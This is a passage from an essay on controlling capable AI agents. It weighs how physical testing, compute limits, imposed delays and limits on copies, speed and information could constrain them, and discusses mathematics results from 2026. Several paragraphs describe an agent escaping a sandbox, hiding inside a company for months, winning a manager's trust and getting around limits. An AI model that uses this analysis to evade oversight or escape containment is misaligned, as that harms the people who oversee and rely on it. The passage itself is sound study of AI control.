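An intelligent agent might also design better experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a laboratory can mix compounds without affecting the result. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the compounds shows which half contains the effective one, and repeating this on the remaining compounds finds it in ten tests. With a million compounds, 20 tests replace about 500,000. The factor saved in this example grows with the number of compounds, whereas Luuk argues that more informative experiments would save only a constant factor.

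Some of the physical minimum would remain. If the bacteria need a week to grow, ten tests that must run in sequence take ten weeks, however well they are designed. Better instruments could also shorten each test, which Luuk says the simulation does not capture. Physical testing therefore probably gives people months in many fields, but the time human scientists take today is a poor guide to the delay.

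### Digital work and the missing minimum

Physical testing offers little protection when an agent can do everything on a computer. Luuk treats this as the main exception, citing examples such as financial transfers and changes to cloud services, which can take effect before anyone reacts. Agents can test a change to a program in seconds and run many tests at once. Much of the work companies want from agents can be done entirely on a computer.

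In AI research, an agent can quickly test a small improvement to a training program, but nobody knows for certain how well it works in a large model until that model has trained for weeks or months. A limit on computing power slows these experiments in a way that a limit on copies alone does not. If an experiment takes ten hours on 1,000 chips and the work divides evenly, it takes 100 hours on 100 chips. A company or government that restricts the chips available for experiments can therefore impose a minimum time on digital research, even when the agents doing it are better researchers than any human.

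Luuk would create similar delays elsewhere by putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a person to turn a key before an agent changes the settings of a power station. Artificial delays are weaker than natural ones, such as the time bacteria take to grow, because they last only while somebody enforces them. A company can cancel a waiting period to meet a deadline.

### The argument that agents would level off near human ability

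A more optimistic argument from 2025 was that agents based on language models would level off at about the ability of an intelligent person. They might contribute to science, but they would not suddenly invent a technology that gave them power over everybody else. Any discoveries would probably come slowly and in settings that people controlled. An agent could not easily improve itself, because a better model would require a new training run, which people would have to approve. Fairly modest limits would then be enough to control agents, much as employers can manage staff who are cleverer than they are.

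The proponent added that extremely intelligent people had not taken over the world, while admitting that people cannot copy themselves. A critic objected that the models' abilities were too uneven for a single ceiling to apply to all of them. AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, but handled long texts worse than people did. The proponent agreed that models would exceed people in some areas but doubted that they would do so in every ability needed for a takeover.

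Results in mathematics have since weakened the case for a ceiling. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. Scientific American reported that in September the company's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. A proof of the hypothesis followed just over three months later. Forecasters had still expected one around 2035, and Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that it might come around 2050.

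Human guidance explains part of the Riemann result, since Alpöge worked with Claude for months and chose the direction. It explains much less of OpenAI's October release of hundreds of mathematical results from a model, most of them produced with a single prompt, as Torres notes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, considers the Riemann proof a warning sign that people had identified in advance. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he expects the same methods to make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. But Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that can prove famous theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

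Skill in mathematics differs from skill at escaping limits. A mathematician has all the definitions at the start, can fail repeatedly without consequences, and faces no opponent. An agent trying to escape a sandbox may know little about what lies outside and may get only one attempt before somebody notices. The people running the sandbox can also change the passwords or switch the machine off.

Some of the skills an agent needs to escape resemble mathematics. An attempt to break into a test network either works or fails, so a model can practise on thousands of them and learn from clear results. That may be why hacking ability has risen as quickly as mathematical ability. Staying hidden in a company for months, or winning the trust of a suspicious manager, is harder to practise because the feedback comes late and is difficult to interpret. Mathematical proofs from 2026 provide little evidence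 about those abilities.

The 2025 argument about training has held up better. Training a new model still takes an enormous number of chips for a long time, and people still control those chips. But the claim that modest limits are enough depended on agents reaching a ceiling in every ability that could defeat those limits, and there is no sign of one in their ability to find software flaws. A company that relies on such limits now depends on agents staying weak at the other steps needed to get around them.

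### What each limit still restricts

Agents' abilities are so uneven that one agent can belong in different columns of this table for different tasks. It may be far better than humans at checking code for flaws but worse at judging how a colleague will react.

| Limit | Copies below human ability | Copies at human ability | Copies above human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Total output, and the chance that one of many weak attempts succeeds | The size of the workforce and of any group that agents form, but not what one skilled copy can do | The amount of work done in parallel, but not the quality of one copy's plan |
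| Speed | How much happens before a person can read it and correct mistakes | How quickly agents act, and how many arguments they can put to an approver | The time people have to respond, if they can understand what they see; a plan that can wait is only delayed |
| Information | Most facts that people withhold and the agent cannot look up | Private details and specialist knowledge, except what a skilled person could infer | Random passwords and the results of experiments that nobody has run; much less of what an agent could infer |
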